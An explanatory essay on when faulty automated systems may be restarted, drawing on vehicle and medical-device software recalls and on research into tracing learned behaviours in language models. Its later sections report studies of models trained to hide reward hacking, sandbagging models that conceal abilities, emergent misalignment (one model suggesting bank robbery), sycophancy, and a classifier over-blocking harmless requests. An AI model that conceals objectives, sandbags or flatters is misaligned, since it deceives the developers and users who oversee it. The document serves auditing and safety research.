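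The released version differed slightly from the one outsiders had tried. Early testers complained of unproductive loops, abandoned tasks and confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The improvements may well have been real, but a quality engineer would still ask for a new sample, because a validation run doesn't cover changes made to the process afterwards.

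## Software recalls in driverless cars and medical devices

AI developers have withdrawn and re-released too few models for anyone to know how often a repaired model fails again. The record for cars and medical devices is longer. Manufacturers must report safety defects to a regulator, which publishes the reports, and many recent repairs are software changes. In a few cases, officials kept counting failures after the repair.

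### How a software recall works

In the United States, a car recall begins when the manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect. It sends the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a report on the defect, the number of vehicles affected, the history of the problem and the remedy. It must then repair the vehicles for free. NHTSA can press a company to act and can investigate repairs that seem not to work, but it doesn't test or approve repairs beforehand.

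Owners take a car to a dealer to fix a mechanical fault, but the manufacturer can fix a software fault by sending a new version over the air, without taking the car out of service.

A software recall differs from a hold in two ways. People usually go on using the product until the maker repairs it, and the maker decides whether the repair is good enough to install. In the bored-hole plant, the equivalent would be to keep the cell running and shipping parts until the new tool arrived, then let the production manager approve the tool. Cars are treated leniently because most of these faults are dangerous only in particular situations, and a ban on driving would strand every owner.

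A recall can even come after the repair. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed a recall in 2025 because its cars could hit chains and gates across a road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers only software older than a November 2024 release, so Waymo had replaced the faulty version months before it declared the defect.

### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had its robotaxis suspended after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

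On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. The department's main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had at first shown them video that ended before the dragging; Cruise disputed this. The department set no end date for the suspension. It told Cruise what steps to take before applying for reinstatement, but did not list them in its announcement, and said it would not approve an application until it was satisfied.

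Cruise halted driverless service in the rest of the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay put after a crash of this kind. It estimated that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the new software had a lower rate would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision. Cruise could test the repair against the October crash by replaying it in simulation, but no practical amount of test driving could validate the repair for the whole class of such crashes.

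Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, so nobody knows whether the repair would have worked in traffic. Even a working repair would have left the department's second ground for suspension in place, because a software update could not restore officials' trust in what the company told them.

### Tesla's Autopilot remedy

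Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its American cars with the system, accepting that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

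The remedy had five parts. Tesla made the warnings larger on two models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and required them to pay more attention near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a new way of switching the system on, because a driver who nudged the wheel could cancel the steering while the cruise control kept running, and might not realise that the car had stopped steering itself. With the new setting, the nudge cancelled both and the car slowed noticeably.

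In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation because of the recall and opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a remedy has worked. By early May it had counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, all of the kinds it had originally investigated. Nine cars hit something in their path, six lost grip or spun, and five crashed after the driver accidentally turned off the automated steering, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

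Twenty crashes among two million cars in less than five months could mean that the remedy had failed, or that it had prevented many others. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. With those figures, the agency could compare the two groups' crash rates.

NHTSA's own tests were stronger evidence because they didn't depend on mileage. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla also left the new way of activating Autopilot disabled by default in cars it had already sold. Drivers had to find the setting in a menu and could turn it off, even while driving. A remedy meant to restrain careless drivers does little if they can decline it. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University,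 said that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy", quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

NHTSA appears to have published no conclusion by December 2026, but it has published how many cars received the repair. Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of them, or 98.8 percent, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate is impressive, since recalls that require a visit to a dealer usually leave many more cars unrepaired. But it measures only delivery, and would be just as high if the update had no effect on crashes.

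In April 2026 NHTSA closed another Tesla inquiry, into a feature for moving a parked car by phone. It had reports of about 100 crashes, all at low speed and without injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In June it closed one into power steering failures in about 376,000 vehicles, after Tesla recalled the cars and sent a remote fix, Quartz (2026) reported.

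### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars did so until the company released new software in August 2025, after which some of them stopped but drove on too early.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer completes. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how they predicted other road users' movements. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind or opposite a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before. OpenAI gave a similar account of the flattering GPT-4o update, in which changes that had looked harmless separately caused the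 fault together.

The first known event happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October an internal safety committee approved an urgent fix, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 cars. A second internal body, the Safety Board, did not decide to declare a recall until 2 December. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

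The fleet kept operating throughout. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, and Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. A district spokesperson told Community Impact (2025) that Waymo refused because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. The pause would have been a small hold by factory standards, covering one city for a few hours on school days.

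Waymo believed that its updated cars already handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its Safety Board had looked at how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall. The district was applying the law, which allows no car to pass, while Waymo was using a comparison with human drivers, which allows some violations as long as people commit more. That comparison is a sensible way to decide whether robotaxis make the roads safer overall, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a known fault is gone, since a partly repaired car could still pass buses illegally less often than the average driver.

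### Violations after the update

The Austin school district complained that five violations occurred after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those violations are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. But Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin on 1 December, two weeks after the last car was updated. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining two from that month.

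On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, and a query is not a finding that the remedy failed (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

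"Most" can mislead here because the periods before and after the fix differ in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count runs to the autumn of 2026, it covers roughly nine months of school after the fix. If the cars drove the same amount each month, a fix that cut the monthly number of incidents by three quarters would still have left slightly more incidents after it than before.

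A second piece of evidence makes that reading less likely. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If the incidents also stopped in March, most of them fell in the two months before the November repair or the four months after it, with more in the later period. The repair would then have cut the rate of incidents by less than half, again assuming steady driving, and some later change presumably dealt with the rest. Because Waymo's fleet was growing, this estimate somewhat understates the repair's effect.

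The citations also suggest that competently repairing the fault Waymo had found might not have been enough. Austin had issued 19 citations before December, but Waymo linked only 12 anywhere to that fault. At least seven of Austin's therefore had another cause, or one that Waymo had not established. Although the hotfix included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around buses, the root cause in the recall report explains only part of what the bus cameras recorded. Samsung had the same difficulty when its second battery caught fire for a reason unrelated to the first.

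### Keeping cars off the freeway

Waymo was more cautious with another fault. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The April measures had dealt with closures Waymo could learn of in advance, while these cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

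The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo suspended only the kind of driving in which the fault appeared, and its cars still carried passengers on ordinary streets. In May it had similarly limited where and when its cars could drive because of flooded roads, while it worked on a permanent remedy for the fault described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

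This second freeway hold followed the factory cycle closely, with a stop, a search for causes, a repair and a staged return. Even so, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

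Days later Waymo filed two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had recorded 11 entries into closed lanes and had no final fix, so the cars are staying off freeways for now (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

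Whether a robotaxi inside the cones in November shows the same fault as one in May depends on how the fault is described. A road worker would see the same problem both times, but an engineer might find that the June repair had worked and that a different weakness caused the November incident. Before the restart, the release authority needs to decide whether it is promising to prevent any such incident or only those caused by the weakness it repaired. California's officials evidently cared about the incident, whatever its cause.

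### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI by November 2024. Most read scans or other measurements and perform one task. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched these devices with the FDA's recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025) and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation.

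Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning a test of performance on data from real patients. Many devices reach the American market through a route that requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, often without a clinical trial. Some devices may therefore have had their first large test in hospitals after release, which could explain the early recalls. Wide use could also explain some recalls, because a device that thousands of doctors use has more chances to reveal a fault than one that few people buy. Publicly traded companies, which tend to be larger, accounted for most of the recalls.

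The 60 devices averaged three recalls each, but this average does not measure how often repairs fail. One device can have several unrelated faults, and the FDA may record a single problem in several product versions as separate recalls. To measure how often faults recur, someone would have to read each record and decide whether a later recall concerned the same fault. The 6 percent of devices with a recall is not a failure rate, since many had been on sale only briefly. The FDA can approve some planned software changes in advance, so a maker may improve a device without a recall appearing in the data.

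### The hospital that switched off a sepsis alert

A device can go wrong even if nobody changes it. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, to warn staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Covid-19 patients arrived, the usual relation between fever and bacterial sepsis no longer held, and the model produced many false alarms. The hospital's committee for clinical AI had it switched off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

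The hospital imposed this hold as the system's user. It could not retrain Epic's model, but it had someone with the authority to turn it off, and doctors could still look for sepsis by other means. A company that builds on another developer's AI model can likewise name a person who may disconnect the model and maintain a way of working without it.

The pandemic may have mostly exposed weaknesses the model already had. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the same model on stays at the same hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. It therefore had a design fault before its patients changed, and restarting it when the old mix of patients returned would have restored a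 poor service. A better condition for a restart would be a new test on the hospital's current patients.

### Counting failures after a repair

These records show that a repaired system can keep failing in the same visible way, sometimes within weeks. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because regulators investigate a repair when they have reason to doubt it, so the repairs that outsiders have studied most closely are the ones most likely to have failed.

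Waymo's recalls give better information on how long a repair takes. The company needed 56 days from the first known school-bus event to the last updated car. It spent the first 38 noticing the pattern, finding the cause and approving a fix. The first cars had the new software six days later, and the staged installation took another 12 days. The freeway repair took 79 days from the first event in April. Over-the-air updates speed up installation, but an engineer still has to learn that something is wrong.

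Faults that nobody reports do not appear in the record. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and the school district gives the evidence to the police. A city without such cameras might have the same violations but no record of them. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry over a single incident in Atlanta, it judged it highly likely that there had been others, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

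At that mileage, twelve citations in roughly nine weeks come to one for every 1.5 million miles. That rate is a poor measure of how often the fault occurs, because it could appear only when a car met a stopped school bus, and most miles include no such meeting. Violations per stopped bus would be a more useful measure, but Waymo would have to publish the number of encounters. Officials could then compare the cars before and after the update, and with human drivers, without the assumptions about steady driving.

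An outsider can recognise a failure in any of these systems, an advantage over a general-purpose model. A bus camera can record what a Waymo car did without relying on Waymo's account, and a hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis. Flattery by a chatbot is harder to identify because people disagree about when encouragement becomes flattery, the conversation is private, and the user may be pleased with it. An AI developer could count conversations as easily as Waymo counts miles, but it would first have to define the failure and then find someone else to look for it.

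Partial holds are also harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways because freeways have fixed locations. A developer that wants to suspend one use of a model, such as answering biology questions, needs a classifier to identify those requests. The classifier may block many harmless requests, as Claude Fable 5's did.

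## Finding the cause of a learned behaviour

At the bored-hole plant, the five whys led to causes people could inspect, such as a worn tool and a counter that read too low. A trained model has no comparable parts to inspect, and a habit that annoys or endangers users may come from thousands of training examples that each look harmless.

Investigators can still learn something about the cause, but their findings differ in strength. A correlated source is a dataset, reward or setting that appears with the behaviour. It becomes a tested cause once investigators have removed or changed it, retrained the model and seen the behaviour change. An internal mechanism is the activity inside the model that produces the behaviour.

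### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is one of the fullest public accounts of tracing a learned behaviour to its cause. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit did little harm and was unusually easy to study because words are easy to count.

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, but the rise was larger after GPT-5.4 a few months later, and staff looked again.

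This time they found that the goblin mentions clustered in responses written with the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that added a system prompt with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as one without that setting.

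The prompt explained some of the playfulness, but goblins had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was a cause. Staff used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same training task with and without creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. That reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but a third of goblin mentions came from other settings. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The same weights produce the answers in every setting, so a habit rewarded in one can spread to the others.

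The goblins could also spread to later models, because developers often reuse a model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, a phase of training in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to use the word too. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

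OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the instruction barred mentions of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, and it appeared twice.

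One bad part at the plant could not spoil another, but a model's output can end up in its successor's training data, so the suspect window has to include models as well as answers. GPT-5.5 was suspect before it had answered any customers because its training data included reused answers. The start of the window was also uncertain, since the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the goblin mentions is good but incomplete. OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward, or counting goblin mentions in a model trained on the filtered data. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but removing its playful prompt would have reduced them whatever the reward had done. The correlation is therefore well supported, but the reward has not yet been tested as a cause. This evidence is enough for goblin mentions, but if the behaviour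 were dangerous, it would leave open whether the fault would return in the next model.

### Searching for planted faults

OpenAI had no known answer against which to check its conclusion. Researchers can create one through an auditing game, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (earning high scores in ways the scoring was not meant to encourage) and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

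One model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people can investigate the same model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained to be less likely to admit to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard for a diagnosis.

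With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most useful tool had another AI model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity, which require access to its weights, did worse. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

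Access to the weights helped in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent spotted this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which concepts were active inside the model. But it spotted the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that needed no access to the model's internals. Agents could also misread the extra evidence. In another case, they received summaries describing a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but they mistook it for sycophancy.

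Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools. There is little evidence of this so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, reports that current tools for examining a model's internals give auditing agents no clear gains.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave human investigators a harder problem. The investigators had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities by doing badly on tests. False alarms counted against them, rightly, because a developer that suspects every model cannot release any. After 160 hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. When the team could train the models as well as question them, it classified two correctly, which is still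 below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

None of these figures estimates a developer's chance of diagnosing a real fault. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges diffusely. In Taylor and colleagues' study, people were trying to fool the investigators, which could make the models harder to judge than accidental cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. A developer responding to complaints usually has an advantage over all these investigators, because users have already described the behaviour and the developer only has to find its cause.

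### Emergent misalignment

Researchers know both the behaviour and its cause in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow subject makes it behave badly on many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money, and few people investigating that answer would have started with the car-repair data.

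To find the mechanism, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case about 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen. Then they tested each feature by steering, which means strengthening or weakening it while the model runs. The feature with the strongest effect responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

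Their explanation is that a model learns many characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Later training can make bad car advice more likely by strengthening a villain, which makes the villain's other habits more likely too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reported that training on bad advice also weakens features connected with giving useful answers. Restoring one of these features brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models tested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar result for a small group of internal directions. Blocking them throughout the bad training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to an untouched model made it misaligned.

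Such interventions are much better evidence than noticing that a feature is active, but they don't always work so completely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering a misaligned Llama model towards honesty reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7 percent to 20.8 percent at best.

Ordinary retraining seemed to reverse the damage with little data. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the malicious answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent. However, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, because the health advice had mainly suppressed the spread of the fault to other subjects.

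*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how robust these reversals are. The researchers trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples appeared to reverse the misalignment and even to prevent another round of bad advice from bringing it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid reversal disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They also found that internal changes which earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently accompany it.

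The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which different AI judges gave the same answers substantially different scores, and describes why the effects of narrow training spread so far as an open question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that emergent misalignment was a fairly easy case to investigate. They already knew the behaviour, could reproduce it at will, and had to explain the effects of only a brief period of training.

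### Taking the data out and retraining

A developer can test whether particular training data caused a behaviour by removing that data and retraining the model, without understanding the mechanism. This works well on planted faults. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.72 percent of the time. They then had an AI judge choose the 6,000 documents most likely to be responsible, which included 97.3 percent of the risky advice. A model trained on the remaining documents gave no misaligned answers.

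Rosser and Lee then tried the same approach on seven habits that nobody had planted in OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Removing the tenth of the training data that seemed most responsible for a habit generally worked no better than removing a random tenth, except for the habit of refusing harmful requests. Another habit was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2 percent of the documents used wording like this, but the model retrained without the suspect tenth used it just as often. Deleting all bold formatting from the data did not stop the model from using bold either. The researchers' best guess is that the model had acquired most of these habits in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. They used a small sample of the fine-tuning data, so a full-scale run might give different results.

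A learned behaviour may not come from a small group of training examples, even when every example is bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers were misaligned. They estimated how much each example had contributed and retrained without the most influential fifth. The rate fell only to 40 percent, so a developer who deleted those examples and restarted would still have had a badly misaligned model. Removing a random fifth instead barely changed the original rate, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent, so the estimates did reflect real differences in influence.

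A deletion test can also miss data that causes the behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied the tendency of its Gemini models to doubt that the year was 2026. They suspected 734 of the 10,000 prompts in an experimental fine-tuning set, because a sample answer to each mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Keeping them but replacing Gemini's answers with ones from other developers' models removed the confusion. The team thinks that when examples of a behaviour are missing, the model falls back on related behaviour learned from the rest of the data. A fair test therefore has to replace the suspect data with better examples.

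Filtering training data can reduce a fault that arose naturally. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that OLMo 2 became more willing to comply with harmful requests after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but only if the prompt also contained a distractor. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs eliminated 63 percent of the behaviour. The search was possible because Ai2 publishes the individual pairs. A company that builds on another developer's closed model has no such data to search.

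The same filtering method failed when Blank and colleagues applied it to sycophancy in OLMo 3. They asked the model factual questions it could answer correctly, then told it it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent afterwards. None of the roughly 260,000 pairs they audited contained an obvious example of this behaviour, and removing 60,000 suspicious pairs did not reduce it.

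Blank and colleagues found the cause in how Ai2 had made the data. In about half the pairs, the better answer came from a large model and the worse one from a small model, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, produced a rate of 0.6 percent. In factory terms, the problem was the choice of supplier rather than any one delivery, so inspecting deliveries could not reveal it. Swapping the labels is useful as a test but hardly as a repair, because it teaches a model to prefer worse answers. The researchers suggest taking both answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

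Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that started the goblins, is harder to trace because the model generates its own examples as it learns. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small model to answer one nonsense word with another and rewarded it for doing so. In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining without the rewarded examples weakened the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples had no effect. The rewarded examples were therefore a real cause of the habit, but standard methods of tracing that cause performed poorly. In two of three runs, ranking training steps by how much they changed the model worked at least as well as the best method. Results for individual examples also changed from one run to the next.

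### What a restart decision needs

Finding a source that correlates with a behaviour is enough to contain it. Once OpenAI had seen that one setting produced two thirds of the goblins, it could have withdrawn that setting without knowing anything about the reward. Permission to restart requires knowing more about the cause, though how much more is debatable.

One view is that a well-tested repair is enough without a full explanation. The bored-hole plant, for example, never studied the metallurgy of its boring tool. In an AI study by Taylor and colleagues, investigators could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging, but training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every model that was. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now to remove any possible sandbagging, rather than wait for a reliable way to detect it. They also caution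 that planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than real sandbagging.

A repair tested only on the visible symptom may leave the fault in place. A developer who checked only for malicious answers would have passed the model retrained on health advice, even though it wrote insecure code. Codex's instruction not to mention goblins would also pass a test that only counted mentions, but the tendency is still in GPT-5.5's weights. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

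The better rule depends on the fault. If the fault is frequent, mild and easy to recognise, a large fresh sample can show whether the repair worked, and the release authority can accept a source that has only been correlated with the fault. If the fault is rare, dangerous or something the model may conceal, a clean sample is much weaker evidence, and the developer should have to confirm the cause by changing the suspected data or reward, retraining and measuring the result. The developer need not retrain from scratch. Blank and colleagues restarted from a version saved just before preference training. A developer that runs the test on a smaller model has to show that the result also holds for the larger one.

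Requiring an explanation of the internal mechanism would keep nearly every suspended model out of use, because the tools are unreliable and even the mechanism of emergent misalignment is still disputed. Internal evidence can still give a warning. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. A rise like that would be a good reason to extend a hold, but the fault might work through some other feature, so a normal reading would not be a good reason to lift one.

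Even when a repair works, the developer still needs to find the cause. A developer that patches the current model but keeps the same reward or data is likely to train the fault into the next one, as OpenAI unknowingly did with GPT-5.5. There should therefore be a separate hold on the suspected reward, dataset or teacher model, keeping it out of new training runs until someone has tested whether it caused the fault. The repaired model could return once tests show that the repair works.

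## Whether a corrected model stays corrected

When the bored-hole cell passes its validation sample, the quality engineer can more or less assume that the new boring tool hasn't upset the rest of the machine's work, and that a hole has the same diameter in the customer's engine as on the gauge. A developer can't make the equivalent assumptions about a retrained model. Retraining adjusts weights that help produce every answer, so fixing one behavior can damage another. The model may also be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each.

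### Answers that only the old version got right

Researchers who study updates call a regression, a case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that flip this way.

Suppose a developer tries both versions on 1,000 questions. The old one gets 900 right and the new one 920, a gain of two percentage points. But 60 of the new version's 80 mistakes are on questions the old one answered correctly, so the negative flip rate is 6 percent, three times the gain. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 72 negative flips, because the old version got 90 percent of the questions right. The actual number is not far below that, and most of the new version's mistakes are ones the old version didn't make. A hospital that had checked the old version on its own discharge letters would need to check the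 new one too, even though the average had improved.

A release rule that limits the rate of negative flips has to state what the rate is a share of. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the cases the old version got right, which gives 6.7 percent in this example. The rule also has to allow for chance. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, running the same version twice will seem to show a negative flip on that question 9 percent of the time. The study avoided this by making the answers reproducible. A developer that can't do so should first compare the old version with itself, then count only flips beyond the number that comparison produces.

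The same study tested whether measurements taken while a model runs could help predict which correct answers an update would break. None of these measurements worked everywhere. A developer therefore can't retest only the answers that seem likely to break, and needs to rerun a broad collection of old cases.

Even a change that leaves the weights alone can cause negative flips. Many services have a search component that finds passages for the model to read before it answers. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced a keyword search with each of three newer systems and tested them on HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly require facts from more than one page. The keyword search had found a relevant passage among its top ten results for 6,484 questions. Each replacement lost the passage for about 2 percent of them. Most of these losses did no harm because the model had already been getting the question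 wrong. Across the three replacements, the model had been right in 79 cases, and in 76 of them its answer became wrong.

That is 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the questions. A service that answered a million such questions a day would give 3,000 to 5,000 newly wrong answers daily after a search upgrade, and its operator might not notice them if the upgrade improved the average.

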